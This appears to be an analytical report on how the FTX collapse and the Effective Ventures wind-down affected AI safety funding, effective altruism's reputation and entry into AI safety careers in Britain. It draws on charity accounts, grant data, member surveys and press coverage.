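The charity's average staff numbers on charitable work fell by 40%, from 93 to 56, but its central support costs fell by only 29%, to £4.4 million. Some of that money paid for the split, and a charity needs an audit and a finance team whether it has eleven projects or two. Professional fees fell more sharply, from £1.7 million to £0.5 million.

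On 30 June 2025 EV UK had £17.8 million left. Donors had restricted £11.7 million of this to particular purposes, mostly CEA and the grants made by EA Funds. Almost all of the remaining £6.1 million was the value of the house. The charity's free reserves were only £62,563, up from £1.3 million below zero a year earlier. It sold the house that November.

The closure has taken longer than EV planned. In December 2023 Robinson expected all the projects to leave within one to two years. The Effective Ventures Foundation (2024) accounts gave the charity's likely end as "2025 or beyond", and the accounts signed in January 2026 gave it as "2026 or beyond". At that point the trustees expected the last projects to leave within the coming year. EV UK was still on the register of charities in July 2026, and the Charity Commission's *Charity overview Effective Ventures Foundation* described it as running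 80,000 Hours, which had left more than a year earlier.

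## Who paid for British AI safety work after FTX

People who lost FTX grants in November 2022 turned to the remaining funders. The main ones were Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mostly gives away the money of the Estonian programmer Jaan Tallinn, and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), the part of EA Funds that made small grants to individuals. Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, yet its grants became harder to get, even for people who had never dealt with FTX.

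### How the bar rises

Suppose two funders have £300,000 each and rank projects by the good they do per pound. Six projects need £100,000 each, and both funders agree on the projects' scores, which are made up for this example.

| Project | Good per pound | Paid for by | After the second funder fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy fellowship | 10 | Second funder | First funder |
| Research team | 8 | First funder | First funder |
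| Online course | 6 | Second funder | First funder |
| Student conference | 5 | First funder | Nobody |
| Independent researcher | 3 | Second funder | Nobody |
| Reading groups | 2 | First funder | Nobody |

The two funders have £600,000 between them, enough to pay for everything, so the funding bar is a score of 2. When the second funder fails, the first still has its £300,000 but now has six applicants. It keeps funding the research team, takes over the fellowship and the course, and drops the conference and the reading groups, which raises the bar to 6. The conference organisers lose their grant even though their own funder has as much money as before.

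Losing half the funding has reduced the good done by only 29%, because the weakest projects lost their money first, though this is little comfort to independent researchers who no longer have grants.

### Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund

In *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's founders, said it would pause most new commitments on AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of the effective altruism community until it knew how high to set its bar for funding. It would still honour existing commitments and make some urgent grants. He gave two reasons besides FTX: shares in Meta, a source of the fortune of Open Philanthropy's main donors, had fallen, and more people were asking for money.

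Staff then ranked nearly all the longtermist grants Open Philanthropy had made in the previous 18 months, along with some from funders connected to FTX. For any two grants, they asked which they would choose if they could make only one. They also estimated how much Open Philanthropy could spend each year if its capital had to last 20 to 50 years, and set the funding bar to match that amount.

About 40% of the earlier spending would have passed the new bar outright. Another 30% would have passed if the grants met certain conditions, such as taking little staff time to investigate. Open Philanthropy's middle estimate was that 55% would pass, so a little under half of the money had gone to grants it might now refuse. But it expected its total longtermist spending to stay level or rise, because it now had more good projects to choose from. Applicants could therefore be refused far more often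 even if spending didn't fall.

The exercise was quick and covered biosecurity as well as AI. Open Philanthropy published few details of the new bar, which its staff understood by comparison with particular past grants. An applicant in Cambridge could not tell whether a refused project had narrowly missed the bar or had never had a chance.

The Long-Term Future Fund also raised its bar for grants at the end of 2022. Its managers calculated in *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) that 28% of the grants they had made earlier in 2022 would have failed the new standard. Applications had risen from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in 2023. By July 2023 the fund had $992,871 in reserve, about one month's spending, and had put on hold roughly the lowest-rated 40% of the grants that met the new standard.

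Under these two measures, about 72 of every 100 applicants as good as those who won grants in early 2022 would have passed the new bar, and only about 43 would have received their money without waiting for the fund to raise more.

Some readers of Karnofsky's announcement argued that funders should spend more in a crisis, because it would be wasteful to let a good team break up if new donors were likely to appear in a few years. Others replied that nobody had to rescue the weakest projects FTX had backed, and suggested three-month grants to help people move to other work. The first group was right about the donors. By 2024 Open Philanthropy was committing more than twice as much to AI safety as it had spent in 2022, though the two figures may not cover the same work. Nobody could be sure of that in November 2022, and Open Philanthropy had just seen another funder's expected billions disappear.

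### Emergency grants

The first organised help came from Nonlinear, a small organisation that supports AI safety projects. On 13 November 2022, *Announcing Nonlinear Emergency Funding* (Woods, Spartz and Spartz, 2022) offered bridge grants of less than $10,000 to people who had been counting on the Future Fund. The application form took under ten minutes to complete. Nonlinear had a small budget and later closed the scheme, sending applicants to the larger funders.

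Open Philanthropy opened its own call three days later (Stern 2022). It invited applications from grantees who had not received all of their promised money, those who wanted to set FTX money aside for its creditors, and anyone else whose funding the collapse had affected. Their work had to concern AI risk, biosecurity or the longtermist community. Open Philanthropy promised to consider the benefits of stability, but otherwise judged these applicants like any others, against a funding bar that was about to rise. It aimed to answer non-urgent applications within six weeks, but said borderline cases might take longer.

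One reader of *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events* asked whether Open Philanthropy would guarantee grantees against clawbacks, so that they could keep spending the money they had. Staff did not expect to offer this. Another reader pointed out that a guarantee might attract claims, because FTX's estate would have more reason to sue a graduate student with no money if a rich foundation was backing them.

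The SFF doubled its rapid grant budgets. According to a comment on *SFF is doubling speculation rapid grant budgets*, the extra money probably came out of its next regular round, so it arrived sooner without increasing the total. The SFF funded only charities and projects hosted by charities.

Suppose Hannah, the imaginary Oxford student, had been waiting for $50,000 from the Future Fund for a year of independent research. The SFF could not have paid her directly, though a project inside EV could apply to it. Nonlinear might have covered about two months. That left Open Philanthropy and the LTFF, which were both raising their standards for grants.

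Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published how many people applied, how much it gave them or how many were in Britain. Five months after the call, a reader asked whether it had led to any grants, and nobody replied in the thread.

### Worldwide funding from 2021 to 2026

No single data series covers these years, and the estimates below measure different things, so a jump from one row to the next may be partly due to a change of method.

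| Year | Worldwide figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | At least $30.6m | Three large grants and gifts | Everything else |
| 2022 | About $117m | Open Philanthropy $73m, Future Fund $32m, SFF $7m, LTFF $5m | Companies, universities, smaller donors |
| 2023 | At least $58m | Companies, universities and individuals $45m, one SFF round $13m | Open Philanthropy, the LTFF, later SFF grants |
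| 2024 | At least $168m | Open Philanthropy only | All other funders |
| 2025 | About $550m | Eight grant-makers | Governments, companies' own research |
| 2026 | About $1.8bn | Forecasts for eleven grant-makers | Governments, companies' own research |

The first three rows come from *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, which takes most of its figures from funders' grant databases. The 2021 row is a minimum, since it counts only two gifts to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a five-year grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, both in California. The 2022 row includes $32 million from the Future Fund, counted only up to August.

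The $45 million in the 2023 row includes an estimated $32 million for the safety teams at four AI companies. The companies did not publish these budgets, so *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* guesses the size of each team, multiplies it by a typical salary and roughly doubles the result to cover office space, computing and other costs. This gives a range of $19 million to $54 million.

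Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives the funder's own 2024 total for technical safety, security and training people for the field. The last two rows add up the amounts in *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), which relies on public grants, job advertisements and funders' announcements. The bulletin counts some money twice, for example when Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot and BlueDot then makes grants. It also puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 total at $400 million, while the funder reports $351 million.

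These gaps matter less than the growth in funding. Coefficient Giving was on track to commit more than $1 billion to this work in 2026. In August alone it committed $352 million, eleven times what the Future Fund gave to AI safety before it failed. Some of these commitments cover two or three years of work, so spending in 2026 will be lower. Even so, funders replaced the worldwide loss within about two years, measured against money that existed in 2022, and have since far exceeded it.

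### Money reaching Britain

Nobody appears to have published a yearly total for British recipients. The table below lists amounts that are easy to identify, but adding them up would not give a meaningful total because they are a mix of budgets, grants and an estimate.

| Year | Source of the money | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $457,000 | A London programme for new alignment researchers |
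| 2023 | Google DeepMind and Conjecture | $2.8m to $20.5m | Estimated cost of their own safety teams |
| 2025 | Open Philanthropy | $2,995,207 | General support for GovAI |
| 2025 | Open Philanthropy | £23,575 | Desk space for the Oxford AI Safety Initiative |
| 2025/26 | British government | £66m | AI Security Institute |
| 2026/27 | British government | £60m | AI Security Institute |

The first two rows again come from *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*. DeepMind and Conjecture have their headquarters in London, but some of the people in the estimate may have worked elsewhere. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* records the GovAI grant, and Longterm Wiki's *Oxford AI Safety Initiative — Office Access* records the desk space. The list leaves out some grants, including those from the SFF to British organisations.

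Open Philanthropy also gave the University of Oxford $5,423,018 for the Oxford AI Governance Initiative, $622,167 to repeat other researchers' work on language models and $264,666 for an AI cybersecurity project. The governance funding was about 14 times as large as the only Future Fund grant in Britain that was plainly for AI safety research.

The largest new funder is the government, which runs the AI Security Institute to test advanced AI systems and research their risks. The Institute's £66 million budget for 2025/26, about $85 million, was more than Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety worldwide in 2022. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) then planned £60 million a year until 2029/30, enough to maintain the Institute's operations but not to expand them. In October 2026 HM Treasury announced an additional £120 million (*Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious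 plan for AI*, 2026). Spread evenly over the four years to 2029/30, that would raise the budget to £90 million a year.

Most of this money pays for the Institute's own work, so outside researchers benefit only from the part it gives away. Its Challenge Fund had £5 million for security research, with up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. The Alignment Project is larger. It had £27 million in February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries, so only part of the money stayed in Britain. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the UK AI Security Institute.

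Universities offer another route to public funding. In 2022 UK Research and Innovation, the state research funder, announced £117 million for doctoral training centres in AI, enough for at least 500 students. The centres could cover many subjects besides safe and trustworthy AI, so most of the students were probably working on something else. But a student with one of these places has four years of funding that does not depend on a donor in California.

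AI companies pay for outside research as well as their own. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services all support the Alignment Project, according to the UK AI Security Institute. Companies and philanthropists also set up a joint AI Safety Fund in late 2023, which Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* puts at over $10 million. This money is useful, but some of the research it funds might show that the companies' own products are dangerous. Researchers have some protection when a government body chooses the projects, but a company can still decline to pay for the next round.

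British public money can also train people who then leave. Geoffrey Irving, the AI Security Institute's chief scientist, and other members of its alignment team left to found Resolution, a non-profit with its main office in Berkeley, California, and some researchers in London. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes $108 million in basic funding and $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The full grant is worth about as much as the Treasury's extra £120 million for the Institute. The research may be just as valuable in Berkeley, but a worldwide boom in funding does not necessarily increase spending in Britain.

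### Small grants

Established organisations came through the shortage fairly well. GovAI, which had a track record and managers to write its applications, received almost $3 million in February 2025. Students and independent researchers, who needed perhaps six months' income and a quick decision, were the most exposed.

FTX's fast regranting programme had served these people well. The LTFF was the nearest replacement, with a median AI safety grant of $23,000, compared with $265,000 at Open Philanthropy. But its typical applicant waited 29 days for an answer even before the shortage of 2023, and by 2026 it was in transition and warning of delays. *AI safety funder bulletin* puts the fund's giving at about $3 million, but this is a guess because the fund had not published a grants report for a long time.

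Other small funders have appeared. Manifund, an online platform founded in 2023, lets individual regrantors decide on grants within days. In 2025 it made 234 grants worth about $6 million, an average of about $26,000 each, while Coefficient Giving made 226 grants worth $400 million. BlueDot, the former EV project, began making fast grants in 2026 and planned to give about $4 million.

These three funders expected to give about $13 million in 2026, less than 1% of the worldwide total. In 2022 the LTFF and FTX's regrantors gave about $16 million to AI work, around 14% of that year's total, although the regranting figure only runs to June and some of the regrants were large. On this rough comparison, funding for small, fast grants has shrunk slightly while the field's total has grown about fifteenfold.

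This probably exaggerates how badly newcomers are doing. Large grants to organisations also pay for fellowships, courses and junior posts, and many people would prefer a fellowship with a mentor to six months alone with a grant. But someone with an unusual idea may not fit any organisation's programme.

Large funders can move fast. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an AI safety institute led by Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, 12 days after their first conversation. An unknown graduate could not expect such a quick decision. Checking 400 grants of $25,000 would also take far more staff time than checking one of $10 million. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its work, so it has a good reason to prefer large grants.

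Resolution plans to hire experienced researchers rather than people who still need substantial mentoring. It acknowledges that recruiting their potential mentors may reduce opportunities for those people. Its grant includes a small budget for supporting researchers elsewhere.

### Dependence on a few donors

Open Philanthropy provided 62% of the four funders' total in 2022, and the Future Fund 27%. Without the Future Fund, Open Philanthropy's share would have been 86%. It still provided nearly three quarters of the larger 2025 total, and its share is forecast to fall to about 56% in 2026. Some of that fall comes from counting more funders, but an organisation that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, refuses can apply to more funders than it could in 2023.

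The SFF is a modest alternative, which gave $34 million to 89 organisations in 2025, with 86% for AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. The estimate classifies organisations by the work described on their websites, so it is approximate for those that work on several subjects. Longview, another former EV project, has grown much faster. It directed over $60 million to AI safety in 2025 and might reach $350 million in 2026, a projection that doubles the total from its first six months. Longview mostly advises other donors, so its growth brings in donors who did not fund the field before.

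Coefficient Giving also has more donors. Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, reported that it directed more than $1 billion to all causes in 2025, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. Up to four fifths of the money therefore still came from Good Ventures, the foundation of one couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Having several donors does not help an applicant much if the same staff decide for all of them.

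The AI Security Institute has made the most difference in Britain because taxpayers fund it, so it does not depend on the fortunes of Moskovitz or Tallinn. A future government could cut its budget, but the institute would not disappear in a week as the Future Fund did. Independent researchers benefit less because they still rely mainly on private donors.

Those donors may also be less independent of one another than they appear. The OpenAI Foundation, which might give $250 million to AI safety in 2026, owns a large stake in OpenAI. Berger expects the AI boom to produce a wave of new philanthropy, and much of it will presumably come from people who own shares in AI companies. In 2022 cryptocurrency and Meta's shares both fell, so the field lost one funder just as the other had less to give. A crash in AI shares could leave several donors with less to give at the same time.

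## Damage to effective altruism's reputation

Within about two years, funders had replaced the money that AI safety lost, but more money does not change the mind of a student who thinks effective altruists are frauds. The harm to recruitment depends on whose opinion changed. Members of the movement run the student groups and recommend careers to their friends. Students decide whether to listen, and employers and partner organisations decide whether to work with people from the movement. Politicians and journalists can use an adviser's past connections to the movement against them.

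Nobody appears to have polled any of these groups in Britain. The surveys of members presumably reached many British people, but the published results do not separate them from other respondents, and the polls of the general public are all American. The British evidence consists of press articles, a few remarks by people who dealt with partner organisations, and the behaviour of politicians.

### Members of the movement

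Rethink Priorities, the research organisation that runs the movement's annual survey, conducted the largest survey of members after the collapse. It questioned 1,312 people with CEA in December 2022 and reported the findings in *FTX Community Response Survey Results*. Respondents' satisfaction with the movement was 0.54 points lower on a ten-point scale than they remembered it being at the start of November.

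The half-point drop in satisfaction is more serious than it sounds. Of those who gave both scores, 43% reported a drop and only 4% a rise, according to a comment on *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, a June 2023 round-up of evidence. Another reader pointed out that scores on such scales are rarely below 7 or above 9.5, because people whose satisfaction is 3 have probably left and don't answer surveys.

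Members blamed the movement's institutions more than its ideas. In the December survey, 58% said the crisis had given them concerns about organisations such as CEA and 80,000 Hours, and 31% had lost substantial trust in the movement's leaders or public figures. Only 25% had new concerns about its principles. The survey also found that 38% were less likely to associate themselves with effective altruism in public, which was the most worrying result for recruitment. Hannah, the imaginary Oxford student, went to her first talk because a friend took her, and a friend who is embarrassed by the movement may not offer.

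AI safety was probably less exposed to this damage than the movement's other causes. Respondents who gave more weight to long-term risks such as AI were less concerned and less likely to distance themselves from the movement. People who favoured work on global poverty and mental health showed the opposite pattern.

Remembered satisfaction is weak evidence, because people may overestimate how happy they were before a shock. The annual survey was already open when FTX failed, so it collected answers from both before and after the collapse. *EA Survey 2022* gives an average satisfaction of 7.16 for all respondents and 6.95 for those who answered after the collapse, compared with 7.26 in 2020. More committed members tend to answer early, which could explain part of the gap, but Rethink Priorities found that satisfaction fell at every level of commitment.

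A year later, satisfaction was slightly lower. *Updates on community health survey results* (Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, 2024) reports an average of 6.77 among 398 people surveyed between 11 December 2023 and 3 January 2024, compared with 6.99 among people who had answered just after the collapse. Yet the later respondents remembered being less satisfied in late 2022 than they were when surveyed. The researchers think satisfaction may have reached its lowest point sometime in 2023, once people had learned more about the fraud, and then partly recovered. Respondents may also have misremembered, since those whose earlier answers the researchers could find had given an average of 7.4 at the time and recalled it as 6.9.

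In the follow-up, 31% of respondents said they had stopped using the name "EA" while continuing to promote its projects or ideas, and 15% had temporarily stopped promoting it at all. Far fewer had stopped going to events (5.5%) or working on the movement's projects (4.3%). The last two figures are surely too low, because people who have left the movement seldom fill in a survey about it. Still, dropping the name seems to have been much more common than dropping the work. Someone who tells a student about "AI safety" without mentioning effective altruism may still send that student to the same course.

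No later survey of members gives a comparable score, but the Centre for Effective Altruism reported that use of its programmes grew by 20–25% in 2025 after moderate decreases in 2023 and 2024. Programme use is a poor measure of opinion, since tighter budgets may explain some of the decline and public interest in AI some of the growth. Still, the movement would have struggled to grow that fast if its reputation had still been falling sharply.

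### EV's restrictions on public comment

The people who could have answered members' questions mostly kept quiet during the worst months. Effective Ventures' approval rule was strictest in November and December 2022, when every public statement about FTX needed approval.

The danger was that FTX's estate might sue and use anything that helped its case, including a careless comment on a forum. EV also did not yet know how much FTX money it held. To work that out, it had to establish which of the two charities had received the money, which companies counted as part of FTX and how much the projects had already spent. A well-meaning employee could easily have published a wrong figure.

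Having charities in two countries made this harder. Legal privilege is weaker in Britain than in America, and American opponents are more likely to sue. If EV carelessly shared something between its two charities, it risked having only the weaker British protection in an American lawsuit. For the same reason, managers found it hard to explain the danger even to their own staff.

EV relaxed the rule slightly in late December and much more in February 2023. After that, staff needed approval only to discuss EV's legal structure or its relationship with FTX, though these were the subjects many members most wanted to hear about. By October 2024 the rule covered only the details of the FTX settlement, its legal implications and EV's structure. The strictest version lasted a few weeks, but some form of the rule remained for at least 23 months. MacAskill, whom many members regarded as the movement's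 main public voice, did not speak about FTX at length until April 2024.

EV lost trust by staying silent. One reader of *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* wrote that a well-run organisation takes charge in a crisis, says what will change and then changes it. Instead, this reader had seen leaders stop communicating and cite legal reasons that did not seem very plausible. In a survey by Moss and colleagues in the winter of 2023–24, 41% of respondents agreed that the movement had "a vacuum of leadership" and 22% disagreed, although the question's wording somewhat encouraged agreement.

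Robinson, who ran EV US, later accepted that the policy had contributed to the loss of trust and made it much harder for members to work out what had happened. When EV pressed its outside lawyers for their reasons, it often found that their advice was broader than necessary. But the few people who could have rewritten the policy were also dealing with the estate and the regulator. Some staff stayed silent even after EV relaxed the policy, because they were frightened or had not understood the change.

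He was still unsure whether the strict policy was a mistake, since it may have prevented lawsuits. That is a fair reason for the policy in the first weeks, when EV did not know what it might be accused of. The failure to explain the policy is harder to excuse. CEA's head of communications had mentioned it in November 2022, but two board members who planned to say more about it resigned before they did, and Robinson never finished their drafts. EV could have told people which subjects were off limits, and why, without revealing anything about FTX.

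### Students and the public

Most people had no opinion of effective altruism for the FTX collapse to damage. Rethink Priorities' *How many people have heard of effective altruism?* reports a survey of 6,130 American adults in April 2022, seven months before the collapse. About 19% claimed to know the term, but follow-up checks suggested that only 2.6% did. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA* gives equivalent figures of 16% and 3% for October 2023. A YouGov poll without such checks had put awareness at 22%. People often claim to recognise a phrase because they know the words in it. For example, about 8% of Americans say they have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term the researchers made up.

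More recent polling found similar results. Between February and April 2025, Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 American adults and estimated that 1% to 2% had really heard of effective altruism. Of these, 65–70% viewed it positively and 20–28% negatively. Under the stricter test of awareness, those who also knew about FTX rated effective altruism 4.4 on average, compared with 5.6 among those who did not. This gap is the most direct sign of lasting harm from FTX outside the movement, but 1% to 2% of the sample is only about 55 to 110 people. People who follow financial scandals may also differ from others in ways unrelated to FTX.

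A poll of university students comes closer to the people AI safety groups hope to recruit. Between November 2022 and February 2023, interviewers asked roughly 1,200 students what effective altruism meant and where they had heard of it. Of the 233 who had come across it, 13 (5.6%) mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* does not name the campuses or their country, so the result can't be assumed to hold for Britain.

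In May 2023, CEA also asked organisers of university groups how worried they were about their group's image on campus. Their average answer was 3.8 out of 10. Only two mentioned FTX. Both said they had seen no effect, though one thought this might change in the autumn.

These results are more reassuring about the typical student than about students who might change career. A reader of the round-up objected that asking where people first heard of effective altruism misses anyone who already knew about it and thought less of it after the scandal. A better question would have been whether they had any concerns, and what these were. People who attended elite universities are also more likely to have heard of effective altruism, at least in America. Somebody like Hannah, with politically interested friends and a group recruiting at her college, was more likely than most students to have heard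 of both the movement and Sam Bankman-Fried.

Even at a rate of 5.6%, an organiser who talks to a few dozen informed students will probably meet one who brings up FTX. Organisers may remember that conversation better than the many in which nobody mentioned it.

The student groups in Britain survived that winter. In April, Tiratelli (2023) wrote in *Effective Altruism Is Infiltrating UK Politics and It's Time We Woke Up* that virtually every member of the Russell Group, an association of leading research universities, had one. He was warning about the movement's reach, so he had some reason to exaggerate it, but he was unlikely to have invented the groups.

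### Employers and partner organisations

The clearest British evidence that organisations avoided effective altruism is Daniel's remark that some were wary of using Wytham Abbey, in certain cases mainly because they did not want to be linked with the movement. He was playing down publicity as a reason for the sale, so he had no obvious motive to exaggerate the problem, but he gave no names or numbers. Avoiding a conference venue is also much easier than turning down a good job applicant, so a think tank that avoided the abbey might still have hired a researcher who had trained at GovAI.

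Labour for the Long Term, which campaigns inside the Labour Party, also kept its distance, telling Tiratelli that it did not align itself with longtermism or effective altruism. This may simply have described its views, but five months after FTX failed, a group with "Long Term" in its name had good reason to say so whatever its members believed.

Donors were more divided. People raising funds for EV's projects said that a couple of significant donors had become more cautious about funding movement-building, a few had given more to make up for the loss of FTX's money, and most had carried on as before. One organisation found that interest had increased. The fundraisers' best guess, reported in *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, was that raising money for a particular cause had hardly suffered, while raising it for the movement had become somewhat harder. On that evidence,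 donors who cared about AI safety could keep funding it without having to defend effective altruism.

The round-up also repeats a claim that people working in policy were unusually alarmed by FTX. One contributor suspected that effective altruists in policy jobs overestimated how much their colleagues cared. Another person on the movement's forum was almost certain that effective altruism had lost significant credibility with important people outside the movement, whatever the public polls showed.

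Neither of them had data. A reader asked whether anyone planned to survey machine-learning researchers, technology workers and academics in relevant subjects, and was told that no such plans were known. These groups supervise doctorates, choose research fellows and hire engineers. Their opinion is the least studied, though it could matter more to an AI safety career than that of the whole American public.

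### Politicians and the press

The British press had more to say, and some of it was aimed at people advising the government on AI.

Tiratelli, a sociologist at University College London, reported in the left-wing outlet Novara Media that Labour for the Long Term had given Wes Streeting, then shadow health secretary, £30,000 for a policy adviser. An informal group of MPs and peers concerned with future generations had received £242,000 from donors including Moskovitz and Tallinn. A source in the Cabinet Office described a "revolving door" between the civil service and research centres linked with the movement.

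FTX prompted Tiratelli's article, but he objected mostly to the movement's preference for market-friendly policies, especially on housing. He had given away part of his income since 2014, as the movement asks. The outlet later corrected two statements about Bankman-Fried. It had wrongly reported that leaders of the movement knew of his fraud for years, when *Time* had reported only that they received warnings about unethical and dishonest behaviour.

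A more personal attack appeared in October 2023, just before Britain hosted the first international AI Safety Summit. *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), by the campaigning journalism group The Citizens, called the government team behind the summit "riddled with conflicts of interest" and objected that it included several adherents of effective altruism. The team, then named the Frontier AI Taskforce, later became the AI Security Institute. Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) took the findings to a wider audience and used FTX to introduce effective altruism to its readers.

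Two of the four people the article discussed had links to effective altruism. David Krueger, an AI researcher, had been a freelance mentor for 80,000 Hours and, according to the article, had received about $2.3 million from organisations connected with the movement. The article did not explain whether this was pay or research funding. Paul Christiano sat on the board of Ought, a research organisation that had received $5 million from FTX in 2022. When Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, where Christiano worked, he was also advising Open Philanthropy and sharing a house with its executive director.

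The last of these would be a reasonable question even if FTX had never existed. A government that takes advice on regulating AI companies ought to know who has paid its advisers and whom they have lived with. The department had promised that appointments would follow its normal conflict-of-interest policy, but it did not answer when the journalists asked what this meant in practice. The connection with FTX is a much weaker reason for concern, because sitting on the board of a group that took Bankman-Fried's money does not show that Christiano gave ministers bad advice. The article quoted a writer who thought anyone with such money should return it, but did not mention that ARC, Christiano's research group, had publicly set its FTX grant aside for creditors almost a year earlier.

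A third attack came from a different political direction. spiked's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023) complained that "the weirdos have captured Westminster" and argued that small, odd subcultures had bought respectability with money from Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried. Critics who agreed on little else used the same convenient argument to discredit people who warned about AI.

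This coverage could have put off a civil servant considering a post on the Taskforce, or persuaded an adviser to leave 80,000 Hours off a CV, but nobody seems to have recorded such a case. Ministers showed no sign of being put off, as they held the summit and went on funding the Institute that grew out of the Taskforce.

Politicians also remained willing to put their names to the cause. ControlAI, a campaign group with about three full-time British policy advisers, began approaching them in December 2024 with no existing contacts. In sixteen months it collected 125 signatories from across the parties for a statement that recognises the risk of human extinction from AI and calls for binding regulation. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* recommends giving the group more money, so it is not a neutral assessment, but the signatures are easy to count. They show that three years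 after FTX collapsed, British politicians could express concern about AI publicly without joining or defending effective altruism.

### Which scandal did the damage

Moss and colleagues ran their follow-up after several embarrassments for effective altruism. They invited people to explain any dissatisfaction in their own words, and 304 of the 398 did. The table shows how many of those 304 named each embarrassment as a very important reason for their dissatisfaction.

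| Affair | When it became widely known | Named as very important |
|---|---|---|
| FTX | November 2022 | 13% |
| Wytham Abbey | December 2022 | Under 1% |
| Harassment | February 2023 | 3% |
| OpenAI's board | November 2023 | 4% |

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Some board members were reportedly motivated by the principles of effective altruism, so critics of AI safety had a new example of effective altruists causing trouble.

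Survey respondents named FTX far more often than any other reason. Recent news is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because only about a third as many people named Sam Altman's dismissal, which had happened just weeks before the survey. However, Bankman-Fried's trial had also just ended, so FTX was back in the news too. Fewer than four people named Wytham Abbey as a very important reason, which suggests that members had largely stopped caring about it, or had never cared as much as the arguments on the forum implied.

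More people gave very important reasons that concerned how the movement chooses its causes (22%), its leadership (20%) or diversity and inclusion (19%) than cited specific scandals, and 16% thought it paid too much attention to AI and other long-term risks. These categories overlap with the scandals. A member who was angry about harassment might have written about sexism, and one who resented EV's silence over FTX might have complained about leadership. One of the replies below the results suggested that FTX had reduced members' trust in their leaders and made them more willing to voice older complaints. If so, some of the damage from FTX is counted in the other categories.

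Recruitment may also have affected the answers. Some respondents came through a forum post advertising a separate survey on harassment, and they were less satisfied and more likely to raise diversity and FTX than those who came through an email.

The December 2022 survey came before the misconduct reports and the announcement of the Charity Commission's inquiry, so neither could have affected the answers. But it does not isolate the effect of FTX, because the row over Wytham Abbey broke out in the same month and some respondents may have had both in mind. To separate the effects, researchers would have needed to question the same people after each event. They would also have needed to account for funding, since FTX's failure cut budgets for events and grants as well as harming the movement's reputation. A student group that shrank in 2023 could have done so because of reputational damage,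 lost funding or the departure of its organiser.

Wytham Abbey may have mattered much more, relative to FTX, to people outside the movement than to those within it, because a grand house is easier to mock than a company's accounts. But nobody asked the public about the house, and the British articles on AI advisers concentrated on money and influence.

Some critics would probably have opposed the Taskforce's priorities even without any scandal. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* argues that fears about existential risk drew attention away from harms that AI companies were already causing, and from enforcing existing laws. Byline Times made a similar objection alongside its material on FTX.

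## Entry into AI safety careers in Britain since 2022

More people have jobs in AI safety in Britain than in 2022, but the increase does not show that the scandals were harmless. If FTX had not failed, the Charity Commission had not investigated EV and Wytham Abbey had not become widely known, more people might have entered the field, or the same people might have entered it sooner or by other routes. A fair comparison would set what happened against that scenario, with everything else the same, including the arrival of ChatGPT.

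The damage may have been lasting, in which case recruitment should have stayed low after funders replaced the money. It may have been brief, with a bad year in 2023 and then a recovery. Or the field may have grown throughout, but more slowly than it otherwise would have.

Counts of applicants, places and jobs would clearly show a fall in the number of people entering AI safety careers. But if applications rose by 40% and would otherwise have risen by 60%, the difference could only be estimated.

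### Advice and introductory courses

The longest series of figures comes from 80,000 Hours, the careers charity that was part of EV until 2025. These figures are worldwide and cover every cause the charity recommends.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications for advice | 2,193 | 5,663 | 7,949 | 9,444 |
| Advice calls | 831 | 1,423 | 1,507 | 1,317 |
| Vacancies on the job board | 3,212 | 4,317 | 5,210 | 5,498 |
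| Clicks on vacancies | 221,906 | 431,602 | 781,381 | 961,519 |

No figure in the table fell in 2023. Calls fell by 13% in 2024, but applications kept rising, and 80,000 Hours says staffing is the main limit on its advice service. Competition for jobs also increased. Each vacancy drew about 100 clicks in 2022, 150 in 2023 and 175 in 2024.

80,000 Hours paid for some of this growth. Between 2023 and mid-2025 it spent $4.8 million on social media advertising and YouTube sponsorship, and its newsletter list doubled in two years. It later concluded that the advertisements were not attracting promising people as cheaply as it wanted, and cut them back. Some of the extra applicants may therefore have had little chance of entering the field.

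The crisis disrupted the leadership of 80,000 Hours. Its chief executive, Howie Lempel, left to run EV UK in November 2022 and decided in October 2023 not to return. 80,000 Hours had no permanent chief executive until January 2024, which it says made ambitious long-term plans harder. It still grew from the equivalent of 24 full-time staff in 2022 to 34 in 2023, but with a permanent chief executive it might have grown faster or turned to AI sooner.

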